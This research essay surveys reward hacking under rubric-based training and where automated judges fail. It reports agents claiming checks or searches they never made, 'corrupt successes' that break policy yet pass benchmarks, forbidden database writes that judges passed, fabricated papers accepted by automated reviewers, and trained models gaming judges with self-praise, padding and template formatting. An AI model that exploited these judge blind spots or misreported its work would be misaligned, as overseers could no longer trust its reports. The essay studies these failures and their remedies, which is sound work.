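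Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI and make the stronger claim that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer qualities than people care about. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort and follows partly the score and partly the designer's real goals. Suppose two qualities matter equally but the score covers only one. If the agent weighs the score and the real goals equally, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent spends 20% of its effort on the unmeasured quality, when the ideal share is 50%.

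Wang and Huang's result is less alarming than the word "inevitable" suggests, because they compare the agent with an ideal use of the same budget, not with the same model before training. If training also makes the model more capable, the neglected quality can improve while still getting less than its ideal share of the budget. They also note that work on a measured quality may improve an unmeasured one, which weakens the effect.

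They also argue that replacing separate measurements with one holistic score makes matters worse, because a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But GRPO also adds up a checklist's verdicts into a single number. Which qualities can change that number matters more. The false claim about bacterial infection could lower a holistic score but not the four-item checklist score.

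### Whether the holistic judges were right

If the holistic judges undervalue thorough answers, the trained model may have improved, as its checklist scores suggest. The panel's agreement with medical and scientific experts supports its use of checklists but is little evidence about its holistic preferences, because the experts judged only single criteria. Mahmoud's team reports no expert comparison of the trained and untrained models' answers.

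The instructions for the holistic judges also put long answers at a disadvantage. For factual correctness, judges were to give 7 to an answer with no errors, 5 to one with one or two, 3 to one with three or four, and 1 to one with five or more. An answer with one error in 10 claims would therefore score 5, while an answer with three errors in 30 claims would score 3, although both are wrong 10% of the time. The judges also had to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none.

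The share of false claims did not rise with the checklist score, so much of the 0.85-point fall in factual correctness may come from this way of counting. Counting this way is still reasonable for the parent, who might act on any sentence and can't tell which are false. A doctor who would spot the errors might prefer the longer answer.

Agreement among the three judges isn't strong evidence that they were right. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges often agree because they all respond to polish. Their main example is an investor pitch for a Chinese education company. They write that three leading models gave it more than 9 out of 10 and all missed that China had banned for-profit school tutoring in 2021, which made the business illegal.

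The details are less clear. The paper prints only two of the original scores, 9.9 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.3 from Claude 4.5 Opus, and its appendix gives averages of 8.7, 8.7 and 7.3 for three of the criteria. Also in the appendix, Claude and GPT-5.1 describe the company as a provider of vocational education, which is not school tutoring. After the researchers had the judges recall relevant knowledge and write their own criteria, the scores were 9.9 from Gemini, 6.5 from Claude and 3.7 from GPT-5.1. Claude and GPT-5.1 criticized the pitch for not addressing the new policy and for financial figures that didn't add up.

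The case suggests that capable judges can overlook the same serious flaw. It doesn't support trusting checklists over holistic judgment, because the original judges were also using a checklist. Another experiment by Song and colleagues is more relevant to the medical result. When each judge wrote its own criteria, their scores had an average correlation of about 0.24. When they only had to use the same five headings, it rose to about 0.62. The holistic judges of the medical answers shared five headings and detailed instructions, which probably made them agree more. Song's team had no human ratings, so the experiment can't show which scores were more accurate.

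Some evidence from human judges favours holistic comparison. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers evaluated the results. When the lawyers simply compared two documents, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they scored documents with checklists written by legal experts, the higher-level document came out ahead in only 54.2% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The two documents got the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria, so most criteria didn't separate good work from mediocre work.

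Better documents in that study also tended to be longer. In 300 extra comparisons, the researchers reversed which document was longer and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share applied to all the comparisons, removing that share would leave the lawyers right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the checklists. The researchers note that length may be part of quality in legal work, where a good analysis covers more exceptions.

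The same study gives a reason for caution about absence criteria, which help only if the judge can apply them correctly. The legal checklists deducted points for faults such as made-up or irrelevant material. When GPT-5.4 did the grading, these deductions cancelled out some of the points that better documents had earned. Its rankings became more accurate when Yang and colleagues ignored the deductions, but ignoring them made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

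Automated judges can also agree with people more when they grade holistically than when they grade by separate criteria. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for instruction following correlated with human scores at 0.536 when it graded holistically and 0.167 when it used separate criteria. A Llama model's correlation fell from 0.470 to 0.166. Neither method was consistently better across the study's tasks, and part of the difference may come from how the researchers combined the separate scores.

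A general bias towards long answers can't explain the medical result, because it would have favoured the trained model. A bias towards short answers could, because the instructions told the judges to reward conciseness. The most secure finding is that the answers became nearly three times as long. They also contained more false claims, yet the checklist score rose by 13.5 percentage points. Whether the answers became worse overall depends on how much a reader values brevity and how much harm each extra error does. To test this, doctors would have to compare the two sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

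## When a report of work is accepted as the work

An agent does most of its work in searches, files and databases, and the judge often has only the agent's account of it, whereas a judge grading a medical answer can read the whole answer. Suppose a clinic's agent must check a child's allergy record before it orders medicine. It orders the medicine without opening the record and reports that the record shows no allergies. If the criterion is "Checks the allergy record before ordering", the judge is wrong to accept the report as proof. If the criterion is "Reports the result of the allergy check", the judge is right to give credit, and the fault is in the checklist, which doesn't require the agent to open the record. Scientific papers raise the same problem, because reviewers read about experiments they didn't see.

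To show that a false report earned credit through gaming, a study needs evidence that something steered the output towards the judge's weak points, such as training on the judge's scores or an instruction to deceive it. The agent studies below don't have that evidence, but they show that judges couldn't distinguish finished work from missing or forbidden work. Training could exploit that weakness.

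### A search that never happened

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tested an agent on questions about a simulated company. One question was whether anyone had created a page involving an employee named Jamie in Confluence, the company's wiki, on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered that it didn't. It cited a meeting and a different wiki page, and had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong.

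Flynt gave the question and the agent's reply to two other models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the reply 0.90 and praised the agent for looking through everything that had happened in Confluence that day. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85.

Flynt's own grading program doesn't use the prose. It compares the agent's answer with the known facts, and its recorded searches with a list of documents where it should have looked. The overall score is

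$$S=(w_a S_a+w_t S_t)(1-v)^2.$$

$S_a$ is the score for the answer, $S_t$ is the score for the search, and $v$ is the rate at which the agent broke access limits. For questions about whether something is absent, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the search 0.7. Here the answer scored 0, the search scored 0.273 and the agent broke no access limits, so the total was 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

The two judges saw neither the search record nor the right answer, so the case shows that they missed an error they had no way to see, but it provides no evidence about gaming. It is also a single response, and a much simpler check would have caught the error, because Flynt had the right answer. The search record matters more when an agent is right by luck. If the page had not existed, the same careless search would have led to a correct answer, and only the record would have shown that the agent hadn't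 checked.

### Right result, wrong procedure

Agents can also reach the required result while breaking the rules, which *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls "corrupt success". The paper studies this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change a flight booking or a shop order. τ-bench scores success largely by comparing the final database with the expected one, so an agent can pass even if it misinforms the customer or skips a required check.

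Three models acted as agents and attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then judged every attempt, using the full transcript, the company's policy and information about the correct solution. It checked six conditions:

- the agent's actions followed the policy;
- its statements about the policy were accurate;
- it reported data correctly;
- it did what it said it had done;
- it respected the customer's wishes;
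- it answered the customer's questions.

A success is corrupt if it fails any of these. The table gives percentages, and the corrupt share is calculated from the two success rates.

| Agent | Retail: all successes | Retail: proper successes | Retail: corrupt share | Airline: all successes | Airline: proper successes | Airline: corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 27 | 60 | 44 | 27 |
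| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 56 | 48 | 30 | 38 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 76 | 40 | 9 | 78 |

No agent handled more than 24% of the tasks properly in all four attempts.

The researchers then read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt. They agreed with 124 of the verdicts, or 93.8% to 95.2% depending on the agent. One type of false alarm came from harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". Because they reviewed only flagged cases, they can't tell how many corrupt successes GPT-5 missed. This matters most for GPT-5's own 27%, since it was grading itself.

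"Corrupt" also covers faults of very different seriousness. In the airline cases, 24% to 35% of the violations were actions that broke the policy, depending on the agent, and 26% to 48% were false statements about the policy. An agent that misdescribes a fare rule but handles the booking correctly counts the same as one that pays out a forbidden refund. A few cases came from flaws in the benchmark. For example, the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent could not carry it out.

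Nothing in the study suggests that the agents were gaming the benchmark. The database comparison was usually accurate about what it checked, so most of these cases are checklist gaps. Still, a shop that chose its agent by the benchmark's success rate would pick Mistral over Kimi and have fewer orders handled properly.

### Noticing what is missing

Judges often fail to notice what is missing from a record of an agent's actions, even though the record should help them. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten written procedures for jobs such as patient intake and aircraft inspection. The test used 200 records of correctly completed work and six faulty versions of each, with one planted failure per version.

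Four models judged the cases and, on average, missed 58.4% of the failures when they saw only the final response and 49.4% when they also saw the record. GPT-5.4 did best, missing 29.0% with the record. The researchers also gave it a structured description of the steps each case required. The table shows how many faulty versions it passed as correct, out of 200 of each type.

| Planted failure | Passed with the record | Passed with the record and the expected steps |
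|---|---|---|
| Step left out | 150 | 157 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 186 | 185 |
| Unneeded action added | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong branch of the procedure | 0 | 0 |
| General rule broken, such as privacy | 0 | 1 |
| Output in the wrong form | 5 | 1 |
| **Total, out of 1,200** | 348 | 348 |

GPT-5.4 almost always detected an action that shouldn't have been there, but it passed most records with a missing step or steps in the wrong order. Describing the expected steps in more detail made no difference to the total, perhaps because the fullest prompt for judges with the record already listed the step names.

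The same model did much better on a narrower task. Singh's team asked GPT-5.4 to list the actions in each record without showing it the expected steps, and a program then compared its list with those steps. A separate prompt checked compliance with general rules, such as those on privacy. This method flagged all 1,200 planted failures, but also 25 of the 200 correct records. When GPT-4o made the lists, the method flagged every failure and no correct records.

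But the researchers had checked the expected steps by hand. When GPT-5.4 tried to extract the full procedures from the written instructions, it recovered only 55% of the steps. The matching program also scored perfectly when given hand-checked descriptions of both the expected and the actual steps. This shows only that the program works as designed, because the researchers had planted the failures in those same descriptions.

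Planted failures can show what a judge overlooks, but not how often real agents skip steps or whether they learn to skip the steps whose absence judges don't detect.

### Credit for unfinished work

Judges sometimes give credit even when the record shows that the agent never finished. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) ran 42 models on 233 agent tasks. In 4,096 of the runs, the judge Qwen3.5-VL-Plus supplied all or part of the score, based on a summary of what the agent did and the files it produced. Simple rules picked out 182 positive scores with little evidence behind them. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed these and found 143 unsupported.

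| What happened | Unsupported scores |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of room for more text | 86 |
| The judge mistook the answer in its grading instructions for the agent's answer | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a command but ran nothing | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one run, the task was to find out which disease killed the author of a pictured book and save the answer in a file. The agent wrote the correct answer inside text that resembled a save command, but no command ran and no file was created. The judge gave full credit, although the answer was available only to someone reading the text and not to a program that needed the file. In another run, the agent reported that a table contained no anomalies. The judge's instructions listed two, and the judge credited the agent with finding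 both.

These errors affected 143 of the judged runs, or 3.5%. Of these, 124 came from the twelve models that the researchers ran on their own hardware with limited room for text, so the rate may be quite different in other setups. The 3.5% is also probably an underestimate, because the second judge checked only scores that the rules had flagged. Human experts scored 100 of the runs, and the average difference between their scores and the automated ones fell from 0.098 before the corrections to 0.049 after them.

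All 143 cases are judge errors, and none is evidence of gaming. The judge didn't detect that an agent stuck in a loop had failed.

### Forbidden changes to a database

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with records of what agents changed. Im ran 2,160 conversations between agents and simulated customers on tau2-bench, a later version of τ-bench, and recorded every change to the database. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passed it.

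When this judge graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final database and the required actions, on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automated verdicts. They confirmed forbidden writes in 11 conversations and found 55 fully correct. The table shows how several judges graded these conversations when given the complete transcript. It also includes a write check, a program that only compares whether the task called for a write with whether one occurred.

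| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The two older judges passed nearly all the forbidden writes, even when they had the policy. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also failed most of the correct conversations, so it had become stricter without getting better at telling good work from bad.

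The write check's perfect result follows from how Im defined the 11 cases, which all involved a write that the task didn't call for. A fairer test uses all 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about a write. The write check caught 24 of these, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. In 25 of the 29 cases that the write check missed, the task did call for a write, but the agent got its content or timing wrong.

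GPT-5.6 Sol's over-strict verdicts raise a question about the corrupt-success rates, which also came from a strong judge that was given the policy. Different standards may explain much of the contrast. Im's annotators counted a conversation as compliant if the final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made mistakes and corrected them. Cao and colleagues counted any false statement about the policy as a violation. Their judge also had information about the correct solution, which Im's judges lacked.

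Im didn't train the agents on the judges' verdicts, so the forbidden writes are ordinary failures and not evidence of gaming.

Im also tested whether gates could prevent such writes. In the strictest setup, GPT-4.1-mini checked each proposed write and sent rejected ones back to the agent for correction. If the write still failed after two corrections, the gate blocked it and ended the conversation. Without gates, 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%) contained a forbidden write, 58 of them in the airline tasks. With all the gates on, the paired results imply that 54 did. Im found no statistically significant reduction for either agent in either type of task.

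A fault in the gates may have contributed. The checking model received at most the last 20 messages of the conversation, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one retail conversation, an order's pending status appeared at character 950 of a message, so the gate rejected a valid change to the order five times and then blocked it. In another, the checking model did not receive the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, so the gate kept rejecting a valid cancellation and return until the agent gave up.

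Im traced the fault in only these two conversations, and in both the customer's request was valid. The missing facts explain why the gate stopped writes it should have allowed, but not why forbidden writes got through.

### Automated peer review

The clearest case of deliberate deception comes from *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), in which a model wrote papers about experiments that never took place. Automated reviewers accepted up to 82.0% of them, depending on the type of paper and the threshold for acceptance. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance.

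The model that wrote the papers got no feedback from the reviewers, so it hadn't learned their particular weaknesses. The reviewers saw only the papers, and even a perfectly consistent paper doesn't prove that an experiment took place.

Contradictions within a paper are easier to detect because all the evidence is on the page. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in papers from five AI conferences, one in each altered copy. Their reviewing system reads a paper in three passes before it writes a review. With four reviews of each paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim, about four times as many as the best of three older systems. Part of this gain came from using a different underlying model.

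The system did much worse on real errors. On papers that their authors withdrew because of a mistake, it found the mistake in 16% of cases, or 26% when similar concerns also counted. These papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and some of the withdrawal notes were vague. But Teo's team also suggests that artificial errors may be easier to spot, a reason for caution about any test that relies on planted failures.

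The planted contradictions measure what reviewers can see and don't involve gaming. Teo's team separately reports that automated reviewers remain vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

### What a comparison with the record can settle

Some of these failures disappear when a program compares the agent's recorded actions with a precise specification of what the agent must and must not do. In the clinic example, the program can search the log for a request to open the child's allergy record before the medicine order. If there is no such request, the agent fails, however convincing its report is. Developers can also see which requirement the agent missed.

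But the log may show that the agent opened the allergy record without showing whether it used what it found. An agent trained on this check could learn to open the record every time and order the same medicine regardless. A second check could compare the order with the allergies on file, but someone would have to think to add it. The completeness gate that passed every capitulation had the same weakness.

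The log also has to be complete. Flynt points out that if a developer puts information directly into an agent's instructions, the agent can use it without leaving any trace in the log.

Specifications can also be wrong or too narrow. One of Flynt's questions was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The specification's answer was no, because her department can't read meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes, partly because Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues. Flynt treats this as confusing attendance with permission. But people can ordinarily know about a discussion without reading a transcript, so whether the agent was wrong depends on how the specification defines knowing. Cao and colleagues found a related fault in τ-bench, where some task definitions left out legitimate ways of helping the customer,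 so the database comparison penalised agents that used them.

Flynt's software reduces the work of writing a specification by observing an agent and drafting one from what it did. A reviewer then has to correct the draft. If the agent never checked an allergy record during the observed run, the draft won't require that check, and the reviewer has to notice the omission.

Other requirements are hard to put into a specification. Flynt excludes style, persuasion and creativity from what the program can grade, and Cao and colleagues note that experts follow many unwritten rules. Even written policies can be open to interpretation. Im and the second annotator read the same policies and conversations, but at first they agreed in only 65% of cases on whether the agent had complied. After they met to settle the criteria and judged the conversations again, they agreed in 74%.

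## How training finds and amplifies the weakness

When a model trains on a judge's verdicts, each mistake does more than distort one grade. It also makes similar answers more likely.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which models trained with checklists began to praise their own answers with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant". Judges often took the praise as evidence that the advice was relevant.

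Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain such a line at first, and the undeserved credit multiplies the odds of including it by 1.05 at each training step. The share of answers containing the line rises to 10% after 50 steps, 57% after 100, and 94% after 150. A developer who tested the judge on the untrained model's answers would probably have missed the problem, because only one answer in a hundred would have shown it.

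These numbers are invented, but they show why a small flaw matters if it is consistent. A fixed judge with a fixed checklist gives the line the same undeserved credit every time, whereas credit at some steps and penalties at others would largely cancel out. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *Rubric Dropout* that large training sets contain many generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn credit for such criteria wherever they appear.

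Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that when a model trains against a learned reward model, its quality rises, peaks and then declines.

### Planting a flaw to see when a model finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has or when the model starts to use them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known flaw to the reward. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge grades each answer against the checklist as usual. Another judge looks only for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

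$$R=R_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary checklist score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The model trains on the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

"Clean" means only that the score doesn't include the bonus. To check the clean judge's scores, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps themselves. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

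The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with detailed constraints. On each dataset, they tried four features: certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. The favoured words included "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench.

The researchers counted gaming as having started when the reward exceeded the clean score by a set amount and, at the same time, a set share of the highest-scoring answers showed the feature. With a bonus of 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earned the bonus. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often as the starting point.

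Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were friendly closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to learn that they earned a bonus. A flaw in a judge can therefore go unexploited for a whole training run, but it could still be exploited in a longer run or with different prompts.

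### Which flaws a model finds first

The researchers call the time it takes a model to find a flaw its *discoverability*. They suspected that a model finds a feature sooner if it already tends to occur in good answers, because ordinary training then makes the feature more common even without the bonus. They measured this tendency with an odds ratio, using answers from the first 60 steps and counting a clean score above 0.5 as success. Here is how it works with invented counts:

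| | With self-praise | Without self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 20 | 80 |
| Unsuccessful answers | 32 | 68 |

The odds of self-praise are 20 to 80 among successful answers and 32 to 68 among unsuccessful ones, so the ratio is

$$\text{OR}=\frac{20/80}{32/68}=\frac{0.25}{0.47}=0.53.$$

A value below 1 means that the feature is less common in successful answers, and a value above 1 means that it is more common. The actual results, in order of when gaming began, were:

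| Feature | Training data | Odds ratio | Start of gaming (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

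Within each dataset, the lower the odds ratio, the later the gaming began. But there are only three runs per dataset, and in both datasets gaming began latest in the self-praise run. The pattern also failed when the researchers changed the bonus. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the three-part format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words on HealthBench, yet gaming began about 190 steps later. Wang and colleagues write that the relationship held for every bonus size, but their figures support that only if the two datasets are considered separately.

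*Exploitability* is how fast the behaviour spreads once gaming has begun. In five runs, use of the feature grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A bigger bonus did not speed it up, and the researchers think the limit was the model's ability. When they asked the untrained model to use each feature, it produced the three-part format in 66% of 300 attempts and the other features in at least 95%. Their explanation rests on one slow run, but if it is right, a more capable model would exploit a difficult flaw faster.

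### What the gaming cost, and whether an agent could spot it

The next table compares the models on tests close to what they trained on: IFBench for the VerInstruct models and HealthBench for the HealthBench models.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
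| Bonus for three-part format | 27.3 | no gaming |
| Bonus for friendly closings | no gaming | 43.2 |

On IFBench, all three gaming models scored worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, only the self-praising one did, while the other two kept part of the improvement. These losses are probably larger than most real judges would cause, because a bonus worth half the maximum checklist score is a very large flaw.

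The damage mostly did not show up on the more general Arena-Hard benchmark. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the model trained on the clean score. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same features.

They also built an agent to find gaming in training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, checklists and total scores, but not the split between clean score and bonus. It compares early and late answers, identifies a possible shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at various steps, and narrows down when it took hold. In the six runs with gaming, the better version's estimate of when gaming started was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the three-part format, which had no sharp start. The agent cost about five cents a run.

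General coding agents given the same logs were less accurate, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Monitors that read the model's reasoning and answers one checkpoint at a time missed the gaming entirely in three of the six runs. A friendly closing looks normal in any single answer and is suspicious only when it spreads over time.

The agent was better at identifying when gaming began than at explaining it. For example, it described the friendly closings as "meta-commentary padding". The researchers tested it only on runs with gaming, so they don't know how often it would raise a false alarm. They could have made a first check with the two runs they had without gaming. The agent also worked on finished logs, so it didn't have to decide during training whether to stop the run.

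### The same decline without a planted flaw

Yang and colleagues looked for gaming with an ordinary judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science prompts that averaged almost 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini, also the weak judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to new questions. The medical questions came from the hard part of HealthBench, and the science questions came from the ResearchQA benchmark. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every answer in training.

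In medicine, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

A reference judge that was always too strict by the same amount would lower the whole curve without changing its shape, so it couldn't produce this pattern. A judge that grew stricter as the answers changed could produce it, but the answers themselves suggest real gaming. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer ran up to the length limit.

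### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of the checklist each time it calculates a reward:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

As before, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the judge's verdict. $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. At every step, the method makes a new selection, dropping about 30% or 50% of the criteria but always keeping at least three. The judge still grades the whole list in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

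The judge must grade all answers to the same prompt on the same selection of checklist items. Suppose two identical answers name the warning signs of a dangerous fever but don't mention the dose of medicine. If only the warning signs counted for one answer and only the dose for the other, they would score 1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce the first and discourage the second. With a shared selection, both answers get the same score.

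Dropping criteria at random keeps the same answers ahead on average, but it makes their leads less reliable, especially when a lead comes from only a few criteria. For example, two answers might each be 6 points ahead of the group's average on the full checklist, one because of a single criterion and the other because it is a point ahead on each of six. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers are 3 points ahead on average. But the first is either 6 points ahead or level, while the second is between 2 and 4 points ahead about 78% of the time.

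The reward is therefore steady for a broadly better answer but erratic for a trick that works on one criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation, and it doesn't account for tricks that satisfy several criteria at once, which also earn a steady reward.

That happens when criteria repeat one another. One medical prompt in the training data asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. Three of its 16 criteria repeat, in different words, the point that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If the method drops each criterion separately at a 50% rate, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a unit, so the three disappear together 50% of the time.

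The same checklist shows how much surface compliance a training set can require. A response must include the exact phrase "ligament laxity" to meet one criterion, and must use each of two medical names for the injury at least twice to meet another.

### Slower decline, but still a decline

This table gives results in percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Late scores are averages over steps 400–600. False credits are criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected.

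| | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine:** peak reference score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Late reference score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Late false credits | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| **Science:** peak reference score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Late reference score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Late false credits | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without dropout, the reference score in science fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. When the researchers extended training to two full passes through the prompts, the model with dropout stayed ahead.

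The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. In medicine, stopping the ordinary run at step 240 would have given a better model than the late average of any dropout run. But a developer needs a reference judge or some other signal to find that moment, and with dropout, missing it does less harm to the model.

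With dropout, the model kept more of the content that takes effort. By step 600, the model trained with 50% dropout met 44.0% of the medical criteria about the user's context, compared with 31.3% without dropout.

Most of these results come from single runs, and in the one setting with a repeat, the two scores differed by about 3 points. With 50% dropout, the 4-billion-parameter medical model had a late score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The apparent gain of 3 points in the main results therefore disappeared in the second run. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this variation, but the 2-point gain in medicine isn't.

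The evidence for block dropout has the same weakness. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the repeated setting, where the researchers compared the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout won by 1.1 points.

Two other experiments were less successful. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the checklist remained. A method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, scored lowest, at 27.0. Those criteria provide the most information for training, but they may also be the ones the model is learning to game. The researchers used a simplified version of POW3R, so the original might do better.

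### Checklists that change during training

Dropout only varies which criteria count, while OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, adds new ones as the model changes. At each training step, it makes eight comparisons per prompt, each between an answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences that the checklist doesn't cover, looks for signs of gaming and turns its findings into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written list.

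In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the checklist gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, and one adds a true but irrelevant remark about acid. They get the same score until a comparison reveals the difference.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general prompts (the first three rows below) and on expert science prompts (the last two). All figures are percentages.

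| Test | Before training | Fixed checklist | Updated checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

The updated checklist did better on every test. Having more criteria doesn't explain this, because criteria drawn from single answers instead of pairs gave only 48.1 on AlpacaEval and 51.1 on Arena-Hard. But the headline gain of 25 points, from 30.0 to 55.0, shrinks to about 2 points after adjusting for length, and the fixed checklist's gain disappears. Both methods seem to have taught the model mainly to write more. The gains on GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, which have known answers, are small but harder to dismiss.

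The study also didn't track a reference judge's scores during training, so it shows that updating the criteria improves results but not that it prevents a late decline. Some of the new criteria are themselves vague. One requires "clear structural organization" with sections, subheadings or bullet points, which a template could satisfy.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates checklists during training for a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a starting checklist for each question from documents found in a search. At each training step, it reads the model's latest answers and adds criteria. Some reward useful facts the model has just discovered, and others penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. A program removes any added criterion on which all the answers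 score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores, up to a limit.

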